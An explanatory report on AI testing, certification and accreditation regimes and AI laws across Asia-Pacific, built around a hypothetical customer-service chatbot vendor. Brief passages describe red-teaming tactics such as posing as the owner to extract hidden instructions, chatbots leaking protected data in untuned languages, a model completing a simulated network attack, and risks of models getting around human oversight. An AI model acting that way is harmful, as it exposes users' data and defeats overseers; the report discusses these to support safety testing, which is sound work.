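# National AI safety testing facilities and compliance verification for multinational firms in Asia-Pacific

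## Testing, certification and accreditation: who checks what

Compliance verification means using evidence to check whether a company or its AI system meets a law, standard or guideline. Governments in Asia-Pacific are setting up institutes, laboratories and approval schemes for this work. Some of these bodies test AI systems themselves, and others approve private firms that do. A company selling one product in several countries has to work out which of these bodies can supply the proof its buyers want.

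Suppose such a company sells a customer-service chatbot to banks, airlines and shops in Singapore, Korea, Japan and Australia. It licenses the chatbot's large language model from another firm and adds its own instructions, filters and documents. Both firms are developers, since each builds an AI model or system, and the buyers are deployers, since they put the chatbot to use on their websites. Before signing, a bank in Singapore and an airline in Australia ask for proof that the chatbot is safe. Buyers in Seoul and Tokyo ask for the same and also want to know that it is lawful in their countries.

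Nobody can check either request as it stands. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define conformity assessment, the general name for testing, inspection, audit and certification, as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are met (ISO/IEC, 2020). A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. "Safe" is too vague to qualify, but "the chatbot must not invent a refund policy" and "the chatbot must not show one customer's records to another" would both qualify. Someone has to write such requirements before any checking begins, and for AI applications the job often falls to the company itself. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) rejects a single baseline for every application in its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety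 and Reliability* (2026). IMDA reasons that a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry bot, so each organisation must set its own pass mark.

Lawfulness is even harder to establish. ISO and IEC exclude the concept of compliance from their vocabulary and note that a statement of conformity does not itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate may help the company make its case to a regulator in Seoul, but it does not bind the regulator.

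### Four words that buyers confuse

Testing means running the chatbot on chosen inputs or tasks and measuring what it does. A tester might send it 50 questions about refunds and count the wrong answers. IMDA advises at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Red teaming is less scripted, with people or other programs trying to make the chatbot misbehave to find its weaknesses. They might pose as its owner and demand its hidden instructions.

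An auditor checks an organisation's records, processes and controls against criteria the auditor has set in advance. At the chatbot company, an auditor would ask who approves product changes, how complaints reach the engineers, and whether anyone tried the Korean version before release. ISO/IEC's definition of an audit also covers products and services, which helps explain why some researchers write about "auditing" a model when much of what they describe is testing.

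In the ISO/IEC scheme, the checker first gathers material and establishes the facts by testing or auditing. Someone then reviews whether the evidence is adequate and decides whether it shows that the product or company meets the requirements. A formal statement comes only after that decision. It is a certification if a third party issues it, or a declaration if the chatbot company issues it about its own chatbot. Under current accreditation rules, people must carry out the review and make the decision, according to *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, advising certifiers that use AI tools.

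A certificate has a stated scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. To keep certificates valid, certifiers repeat their checks from time to time, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. A one-off test report isn't followed by repeat checks, so it only records what the chatbot did on the days it was tested.

Accreditation applies to the organisations that do the checking. An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier and formally recognises that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a defined kind of work. A salesperson who tells the Singapore bank that the chatbot "is accredited" has therefore misused the word. The chatbot can hold a certificate, which may come from an accredited firm.

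### The company, its customer and the third party

The same 50 refund questions carry different weight depending on who sends them. If the company's own engineers send them, the check is first-party. It is still first-party if an outside consultant, however well known, sends them on the company's behalf and under its control. ISO/IEC explain this using the example of internal audits.

If the bank runs the questions before it buys, or hires someone to run them, the check is second-party, because the bank has a user's interest in the answer. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups as second parties, along with regulators that enforce product laws to protect the public. On a strict reading, then, a regulator's test of the chatbot is a second-party check, despite the regulator's official status.

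A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. In a real case that closely resembles the chatbot, IMDA worked with Singapore Airlines and the testing firm Resaro on a third-party test of the airline's search assistant, which also runs on a large language model. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* is Resaro's own account of the test. The partners said they aimed to develop a method that later testers could copy.

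A company can pay the third party that checks it. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority. It defines impartiality separately, as freedom from bias and conflicts of interest, and a checker can have one without the other.

### The chain of trust

A bank in Singapore has no easy way to judge a report from a laboratory it has never heard of. Older industries dealt with this problem by building a chain of checks. A standard sets the requirements, a laboratory or certifier checks a product or company against them, and an accreditation body checks the laboratory or certifier. The bank can trace a certificate to the firm that issued it, then to the body that accredited that firm, and see at each step what the recognition covers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* makes clear that ISO itself certifies nobody, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from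 another body, and its worth depends on which body issued it.

Accreditation bodies apply a different rulebook to each kind of checker, as the list in Cofrac's *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body, shows. Three of these matter here:

- ISO/IEC 17025 governs laboratories. An accredited laboratory has shown that it can perform specific tests competently, and IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from another accreditation body, lists staff, methods, equipment and the validity of results among the things assessors examine.
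- ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. The edition from ISO/IEC (2012) was still current in mid-2026, while DIN's *Conformity assessment*, a project notice from the German standards institute, lists a final draft of its successor.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1, from ISO/IEC (2015), governs bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the policies and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its affairs.

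Accreditation covers only specific activities, so a laboratory's accreditation for electrical safety does not show that it can test chatbots competently.

Accreditation bodies must also be checked, usually through peer assessment, in which representatives of other bodies in the same agreement group examine the candidate. Such groups make mutual recognition possible, meaning that one country or body agrees to accept another's test results or certificates. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* records that on 1 January 2026 a single organisation took over from the two that had overseen the accreditation of certifiers and of laboratories. Its recognised regional branch for Asia-Pacific is APAC, according to APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*.

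The standard, certifiers and accreditation bodies needed to check how a company manages its AI already exist, so the chatbot company could buy a certificate today. Intertek (2025) announced that JAS-ANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited it to certify businesses anywhere in the world to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. UKAS has accredited the certifier BSI for the same standard and described this as a first in the field.

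The system for checking tests of the chatbot itself is looser because the testing standard is still being developed. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. Meanwhile, testers can use voluntary guidelines such as IMDA's. Two competent laboratories may still ask the same chatbot different questions and set different pass marks, which will make it hard for the bank to compare their reports.

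### Model, application and organisation

Whoever does the checking must also decide what to check. *Auditing large language models* (2023) argues that effective assurance requires a combination of three types of audit: governance audits, which examine the organisation's processes, and model and application audits, which examine how the technology performs.

The model is what the company licenses. The application is the whole system the bank's customers use: the model, the written instructions that set its tone and limits, the filters that screen questions and replies, and the documents it draws its answers from. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that these additions significantly change how safe the application is, although most safety testing still concentrates on the model. The paper presents a testing framework that they tried out on applications inside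 their own organisation.

The bank therefore learns little about the chatbot from the model's pass. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, one of several government-backed bodies that study and test AI systems for safety risks, gives an example. A general-purpose model that makes things up may produce a false historical fact, whereas a customer-service chatbot with the same weakness may produce a false refund policy, and one that can act may pay out the wrong refund. No test of the model alone could catch the false refund policy, because the model does not have the company's refund rules. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also warns that a model with high scores on public leaderboards can still fail once a company has combined it with its own data and filters.

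A pass for the chatbot doesn't show that the underlying model is safe either. The chatbot may pass because a filter catches offensive replies that the model still generates. Another company that licenses the same model without the filter can't rely on that result. Correct answers can also hide faults within the chatbot. IMDA describes an application that retrieves irrelevant documents but happens to answer correctly, and it may get the next question wrong. IMDA therefore recommends testing the parts as well as the final output.

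A further difficulty is that a chatbot sold in four countries is hardly one application, since it speaks different languages and draws on different documents in each. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports on an exercise with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, in which simulated applications tended to disclose protected data more quickly in languages they had not been tuned for. These early observations on mock applications do not show how large the gap would be in a commercial product, but they give the buyer in Seoul enough reason to ask which language the tester used. The buyer should also ask about content. For harmful or prohibited content, IMDA's starter kit recommends one benchmark for Western contexts and lists two more, for Singapore and for Southeast Asia, as in development in January 2026. It has none for Korea or Japan.

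Auditing a company is different from testing its products. A company may pass an audit of its AI policy, risk register and named person in charge, and still release a chatbot that promises customers refunds that don't exist. A chatbot that behaves well this month may also come from a company that has no way to detect when its supplier updates the model. The standards treat the two separately. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for certifiers of AI management systems, allows a management-system certificate to feed into a product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 to avoid repeating the same checks, but not to replace that scheme.

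The bank should therefore care most about tests of the application. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from an IMDA subsidiary that works with industry on AI testing, calls for shifting effort towards these tests. The foundation's sandbox pairs testing firms with companies using AI, and the testing firms must be able to distinguish application tests from model tests. However, application tests are also the least settled kind. Singapore AISI describes the field as still maturing and its results as hard to compare across deployments. Model benchmarks are easier to compare but less closely reflect what a bank's customers will see.

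### Who should do the checking

Some people want government bodies to do the testing, through AI safety institutes and national laboratories that do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. Others would leave it to private firms approved by a public or government-linked body, as Singapore began to do with five firms in October 2026, so that buyers can find competent testers while the skill is still scarce. A third group prefers certifiers who work to international standards, in the hope that a certificate from one country will be recognised in others. Sceptics think all three approaches promise more than they deliver. They can point to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which cautions that approval of a tester does not guarantee that a system is safe and that an assessment does not cover changes made after it.

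## What AI rules in Asia-Pacific ask companies to prove

South Korea, China and Vietnam have AI rules that companies can be penalised for breaking. Japan and Taiwan have AI statutes without penalties for companies, while Singapore, Australia and India rely on voluntary guidance alongside older laws on privacy, finance and health. Only Vietnam's general AI law requires some companies to obtain a certificate from an outside body before launch, and only for systems on a government list. In the other countries, companies mostly rely on documents they have written themselves to prove compliance.

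### South Korea: which companies have duties

Korea was the first country in the region to adopt a comprehensive AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a chatbot company in Singapore is covered once it serves customers in Korea, even without an office in Korea. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, written before the government issued the Act's implementing decree, suggests that even an indirect effect on the Korean market could be enough.

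The Act also distinguishes developers from deployers, but it counts a company that builds its product on another firm's AI as a deployer. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), the Seoul lawyer 이 describes a typical deployer as a company that connects an outside language model to the customer-service chatbot on its shopping site. Korean law may therefore treat a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model as a deployer, even though engineers would call it a developer. A company can be both, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a client note from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. A company doesn't become a deployer just because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

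For an ordinary customer-service chatbot, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Under Article 31, a company offering generative AI must notify users in advance, whether in the contract, the manual, the terms of service or on the screen, and must label what the system produces. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains that a chatbot can use a logo, a pop-up or an explanation in its interface. Synthetic content that users can download or share needs a clearer mark. If the company chooses a label that only machines can read, it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, according to another note by Shin & Kim. These duties do not apply where the use of AI is already obvious.

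A company can easily prove all this with dated screenshots, the Korean text of the notice and a copy of the terms. No outside checker is involved.

Article 32 places a heavier duty on developers of very large models. It applies to models that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to affect fundamental rights widely. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If this duty applies to the chatbot at all, it falls on the supplier of the underlying model. The chatbot company's customers may never see the results sent to the ministry.

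### High-impact AI in Korea

The longest list of required evidence concerns high-impact AI. The Act uses this term for systems that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in one of the areas it names. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists ten:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
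- healthcare services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of school pupils

The government can add other items by decree. Coverage depends on where a company uses the system, whatever its industry. The lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls under the hiring item.

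Article 33 requires every company to review whether an AI product or service is high-impact before offering it. The ministry's guidelines set a two-step test. The company first checks whether the system is used in a listed area. It then weighs how serious and far-reaching the risk is, how often it might arise, what happens if the system malfunctions and how much a person really intervenes. Software that corrects spelling in a CV and software that ranks candidates are both used in hiring, but only the ranking effectively decides who is rejected. A company also cannot rely on an employee's sign-off on the final decision if that employee simply copies the ranking.

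A company that concludes its AI systems are not high-impact still has to be able to prove that it checked. The same column advises it to record which systems it compared with which areas, and why it judged the effect insignificant. If it cannot decide, it can ask the minister for confirmation by submitting a description of the service and an overview of the training data. The reply can take a long time, so the company has to allow for it in the launch schedule. The ministry also runs a free support desk, whose staff give advice but do not decide whether a product is high-impact.

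Once a system is high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to:

- run a risk management plan
- run a plan for explaining the system's results, including the main criteria and an overview of the training data
- take measures to protect users
- put people in charge of supervising the system
- keep documents that prove all this for five years

It must also publish the main points of the two plans, its user protection measures, and the name and contact details of the person in charge. It may leave out trade secrets.

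A refund chatbot in a Seoul shop would fall outside all of this on any ordinary reading, but the same software could be covered if a bank extended it to assess loan applications. The chatbot company should therefore review the software for a stated use, and repeat the review when a customer wants to use it for something new.

None of these duties involves a third party. The company classifies its own system, writes its own plans and keeps its own records. Any check by the ministry comes afterwards. Under Article 40, officials who suspect a breach can visit the premises, examine business records and demand data.

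### Voluntary certification and the rules of 21 July 2026

Article 30 of the Act supports outside checks but does not require them. Its title in the official contents list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". Providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance", in the translation used by *Korea's New AI Law*, a commentary from ECIPE, a trade policy think tank in Brussels, but they can legally launch without a certificate. Under the Act, companies should also try to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but they don't have to. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) reports that when the ministry released its first draft decree in September 2025, it said it intended to offer consulting and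 money for both certification and these assessments.

New subordinate rules followed on 21 July 2026. NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) reports that the science minister can now confirm a product as an "AI product or service", which helps its maker sell to public bodies. A foreign buyer could easily misread this confirmation, which means only that the product uses AI. The May draft had an industry association confirm that a product contained AI technology, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Neither version involves a safety test, and the confirmation is separate from the ministry's answer on whether a system is high-impact. A salesperson would therefore be wrong to offer it to the shop in Seoul as proof of either safety or compliance.

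The rest of the July package mostly promotes the industry. It sets conditions for founding AI research institutes, opens a public venture fund to AI start-ups and makes more people eligible for help with the cost of AI services.

### Confusion over what counts as high-impact

Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure what it required of them. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026 (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned what counts as high-impact, together 71% of the total. The enquiries show where the guidelines were still unclear, but not how many companies misunderstood the rules.

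Much of the trouble comes from the words "significant impact". A law professor at Hanyang University told the newspaper that people can judge this differently, and wanted the criteria moved from ministry notices into the statute or a binding decree. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports harder cases that a lawyer from the firm Bae, Kim & Lee raised at a seminar in November. A lender that builds its own AI to screen loans might argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer, because it provides loans to its customers but doesn't provide AI to anyone. Applicants might then never learn that AI had screened them. The lawyer did not endorse that reading and asked for wording that would rule it out. It is also unclear whether the loan item covers insurance pricing or automated investing, or whether the hiring item covers other personnel decisions.

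Official statements have also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government said that only fully autonomous vehicles, at Level 4 or above on the industry's scale, met the high-impact threshold at the time, according to the news agency AJP. Taken literally, that would exempt nearly every company from Article 34. But Shin & Kim's February note names recruitment and loan screening as the areas to watch, and the ministry's guidelines describe a test that a candidate-ranking tool could well meet. Companies in those fields would be unwise to rely on the January statement.

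The confusion limits what a verifier can offer. An auditor can check that a risk management plan exists and that staff follow it, but only the ministry, and in the end a court, can decide whether the law required the company to have one.

The Act may also change. Members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) may do. But in November the government's National AI Strategy Committee resolved to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026), though it allowed for fast legislation if misuse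 of AI came to threaten people's lives or basic rights.

### Local representatives, fines and the grace period

A foreign company without an address or place of business in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
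- an average of more than one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry

The representative submits the safety results for very large models, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company meet the high-impact duties. The revenue threshold for AI services is low enough to include a mid-sized vendor. A smaller vendor does not need a representative but must still meet the other duties.

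Fines under the Act are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company that fails to notify users, lacks a required representative or disobeys a corrective order. For a missing label or risk management plan, the ministry must first issue a corrective order and can fine the company only if it disobeys. An order to stop a non-compliant practice could cost a multinational far more than the fine, which it would hardly notice.

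The ministry has delayed even these penalties by announcing a grace period of at least a year, during which it investigates and fines only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life or a violation of human rights. The duties have applied since January 2026, so a company that waits for the first fines before complying is already in breach. The grace period is due to end in January 2027. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, called for an extension, arguing that fines would cause confusion while detailed criteria remain unsettled, according to 김 (2026), in *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"…중소·스타트업도 "준비 안 됐다"*. Small firms and start-ups also said they were not ready.

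### China: filing before launch

China requires more evidence before launch than Korea does, and a government office reviews it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exclude tools that a company does not offer to the public there. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators have interpreted this condition broadly enough to include general-purpose public chatbots.

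The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider submits its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials review the file and can try out the service themselves. In practice, the provider waits for a filing number before opening the service to the public.

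The assessment covers the training data, the model's answers and the provider's safeguards, and it has numerical pass marks. The requirements were set out in a February 2024 technical document, which the authorities later developed into a national standard. The document allowed providers to do the assessment themselves or commission a third party. An outside laboratory can therefore prepare the evidence, but its report does not replace the regulator's review.

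A company that builds on a model already on the regulator's list can register with the local office instead of going through the longer procedure. This would be the natural way into China for the chatbot company, but it would have to replace its usual model with a Chinese one and test the new combination from scratch. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies block it. Domestic providers risk warnings, correction orders and suspension, as well as fines under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

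### Vietnam: a certificate for listed systems

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any high- or medium-risk system before putting it into use.

A high-risk system must go through conformity assessment before use and again after any significant change. If the system is on a list issued by the Prime Minister, a registered or recognised conformity assessment body must carry out the assessment and certify the result. For all other high-risk systems, the provider may do the assessment itself or hire such a body. A company therefore can't tell from the statute whether it needs a certificate without also checking the list.

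Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam. If their system requires the certificate, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Systems already in use when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The law leaves the amount of administrative fines to the government.

The refund chatbot would probably not be classed as high-risk, but its provider would still have to make sure people can tell they are talking to a machine.

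### Japan, Taiwan, Singapore, Australia and India

Japan's AI law gives the buyer in Tokyo grounds to ask for very little. The statute passed in 2025 calls for businesses to cooperate with principles such as transparency and risk reduction but contains no sanctions, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Governance Is Growing in Asia-Pacific* (2025), a law firm's survey for multinational employers.

Japan may later add an official scheme for outside checks, but its work on one hasn't yet produced anything a company can buy. The country's AI Safety Institute set up a working group on conformity assessment, which *適合性評価SWGの紹介* (髙村, 2025) introduced at a meeting in October 2025. In its first year, the group consulted accreditation bodies and experts on standards. It planned to bring in certifiers, laboratories and the companies they would examine, starting the following year, and to draft a scheme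 acceptable to all of them. The institute published the group's first annual report, *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (AISI Japan, 2026), in April 2026.

Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. Most of it instructs government agencies. The Ministry of Digital Affairs is to develop a framework for classifying risks, and other ministries are to write rules for their own sectors. The act sets no fines for companies, and any duty to test or certify will have to come from those later rules.

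Singapore has chosen not to pass a comprehensive AI law and relies on existing rules for finance, healthcare, employment and other fields to address AI risks. Its testing guidance, including the starter kit described earlier, is voluntary.

In 2024 Australia proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but by late 2025 it had turned to a lighter approach. In October 2025 its National AI Centre issued the voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which sets out six practices. One is to measure and manage risks, and another is to test and monitor systems, and a company can follow both without hiring anyone from outside.

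India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines are also voluntary. They set out seven principles, including fairness and accountability, and recommend that the country's AI Safety Institute provide technical expertise. Fisher Phillips advises companies in India to audit their processes against laws that already bind them, especially the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

### Regulators of privacy, finance and medicine

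These older laws can demand more than the AI rules do, and their regulators can act faster. In February 2025, almost a year before Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, the country's data protection authority announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible privacy breaches. For a consumer product, that does more damage than a fine of 30 million won. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority also planned on-site inspections of AI agents in 2025 and reviews of how legal and personnel services use personal information. A company whose chatbot can look up customers' orders should expect questions about personal data well before questions about high-impact AI.

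The bank in Singapore is asking for proof because of its financial regulator. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Under the guidelines, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems, including any it buys from other companies, assess how much each one matters and control each one from development to retirement. To do this for a chatbot it buys, the bank needs information from the vendor, so it will pass the regulator's questions to the vendor through the contract.

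Medical devices are the clearest example of a compulsory outside check. Korea, Japan, Singapore and Australia all regulate software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Unless the product is low-risk, its maker generally has to give a regulator or an approved assessment body satisfactory evidence that the software performs as intended before selling it. If the chatbot company let its product advise patients on their symptoms, the product could need a review before sale instead of just notices and labels.

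### How often the law requires a certificate

The table covers the general AI rules only. The entries for Japan, Singapore, Australia and India reflect the position in November 2025.

| Country | Main rule | Does it bind foreign companies? | Evidence | Third-party check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | Yes, if they affect the Korean market or users | Notices, labels and a self-review; plans and five years of records for high-impact AI | Encouraged | Up to 30 million won, mostly deferred until January 2027 |
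| China | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force August 2023 | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules | Optional; the regulator reviews the file | Warning, correction, suspension or blocking; fines under other laws |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force March 2026 | Yes, with a local contact for high-risk systems | Self-classification; conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Required for listed systems, optional for other high-risk ones | Fines set by the government |
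| Japan | AI law of 2025 | It expects cooperation from businesses in Japan | None specified | Absent | None |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, passed December 2025 | It mainly addresses government agencies | Left to later sector rules | Absent so far | None |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | No | Test results, if the company follows the guidance | Encouraged | None |
| Australia | *Guidance for AI Adoption*, October 2025 | No | Records of risk management and testing, if the company follows the guidance | Absent | None |
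| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | No | Alignment with seven principles, if the company follows them | Absent | None |

For the chatbot as first described, no general AI law in the four countries where the company sells it requires a certificate, though having one can help to show diligence. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 should produce many of the records a Korean inspector would ask for, such as a risk plan and the name of the person in charge. But Shin & Kim's list of duties under the Korean Act contains no exemption for certificate holders, so the company would still have to publish its plans, notify its users and review each product before launch.

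The documents behind the certificate may be more useful to the Korean buyer than the certificate. The lawyer who explained the high-impact test advises companies that buy AI from a developer to secure a contractual right to the developer's classification and the reasons for it. A deployer may have to prove that someone else did the work, and it can only do so if it holds the documents.

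## The case for testing by government institutes and national laboratories

A chatbot company that licenses its language model from another firm has limited ability to examine how the model works, and so does a bank that buys the chatbot. If the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a poison, both will probably learn this from someone else. Supporters of public testing want the state to be the one that tells them. They argue that a government institute can ask for a model before it goes on sale, handle secret information about weapons, and report a bad result without losing a client. It can also test in the local language.

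Several governments in the region have acted on this argument. Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, Australia's started work in June 2026, and Japan's had about 30 staff by March 2026. These institutes mostly study advanced AI, write guidance and advise their governments. None of the three lists a test that a company can order. A company that needs something to show a buyer can seek a certificate from a separate Korean body, the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), or use a free testing tool from Japan.

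### What a state tester can do

Kim Myung-joo, the director of Korea's institute, argues that evaluation matters more as AI advances faster, because someone has to judge whether to control a model, and that people look to the national institutes for this as objective state bodies (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). A private laboratory might reach the same finding about a model, but a government that means to restrict a product will want evidence from a body that answers to it.

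The most practical argument for government testing is access to unreleased models. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that UK AISI received OpenAI's latest model before release and tested it on a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take a security expert an estimated 20 hours. Learning this before attackers have the model gives the developer time to add safeguards and the government time to warn network operators. UK AISI also lists an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which it carried out with its American counterpart before that model's release.

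Secrecy is another reason to involve the state. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which answers would help, and a file of such answers is itself dangerous. Governments already employ people with that knowledge and the security clearance to hold it. Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The government bodies behind Japan's institute include the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry. But a government could also clear private testers, as it clears defence contractors, so secrecy is a stronger reason for state control of the dangerous material than for a state laboratory.

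A public institute also gets its money from a government budget rather than from fees. A private laboratory that fails a client's chatbot may lose that client, whereas Korea's institute gets the same funding the next year whatever it finds about a foreign model. But the institute depends on the ministry that funds it, so its independence is less certain when the model is Korean.

Language differences are another argument for government testing. In a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim said that the same AI can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a score from abroad cannot establish how it will behave for Korean users. This matters to the buyer in Seoul because IMDA's starter kit has no benchmark for Korean content. Korea's institute has built its own Korean test data, and Japan's institute began a project in October 2025 to build a shared safety benchmark for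 language models with developers. Public money suits this work because a single laboratory has little reason to pay for a test set that its competitors will use. But once the test set exists, a private laboratory in Seoul can run it as well as an official can.

When the Australian government announced its institute in November 2025, two Australian researchers made a narrower case, which did not include a public laboratory to check products such as airline chatbots. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland told Information Age, a technology magazine, that other parts of government already dealt with current AI risks and with adoption, so the institute should concentrate on frontier AI (the most advanced models at any given time). He wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could negotiate for access. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the same university and at MIT, wanted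 money for computing as well as for staff.

Kim hopes Korea can take on a more ambitious role, inspecting the most important AI systems of the United States and China, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*. The two countries are unlikely to let each other inspect these systems, so a third country might have to do it. Korea would first need the technology and the testing skill.

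### How a government sets up an institute

A government first needs a legal entity to house the testers. Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a research body under the science ministry. Using an existing body is quick because it already has a payroll and a purchasing office. The institute opened about 14 months before the AI Basic Act took effect. But it has neither its own budget nor control over its hiring. Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, wants to amend the Act to give it both.

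In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries concerned set policy and instruct the AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) reports that 12 ministries and offices and five research or technical agencies take part. Australia made its institute part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

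The government also has to decide which risks the institute will look for and what happens when it finds one. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* names risks that need managing at national level, such as models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could get around human oversight. For each kind of risk, the institute works out indicators and methods with companies and universities, then builds the data sets and tools and runs the tests, but it does not license anything. According to Kim, the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or limit what it can do.

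Budgets and staff sizes vary a great deal. Lee's office collected the figures below, except for the British headcount, which the British institute published. The dollar amounts are approximate.

| Country | Staff, September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 billion won ($5.9 million) |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | More than 80 billion won ($53 million) |
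| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 billion won ($15 million) |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | – | 121.6 billion won ($80 million) |

The staff numbers are not directly comparable, because the Korean figure counts only the people who test models, while the British figure covers the whole organisation. Counts also differ between sources. Japan's institute, for example, put the American staff at about 60 in March. Even so, Britain's budget is nearly 14 times Korea's.

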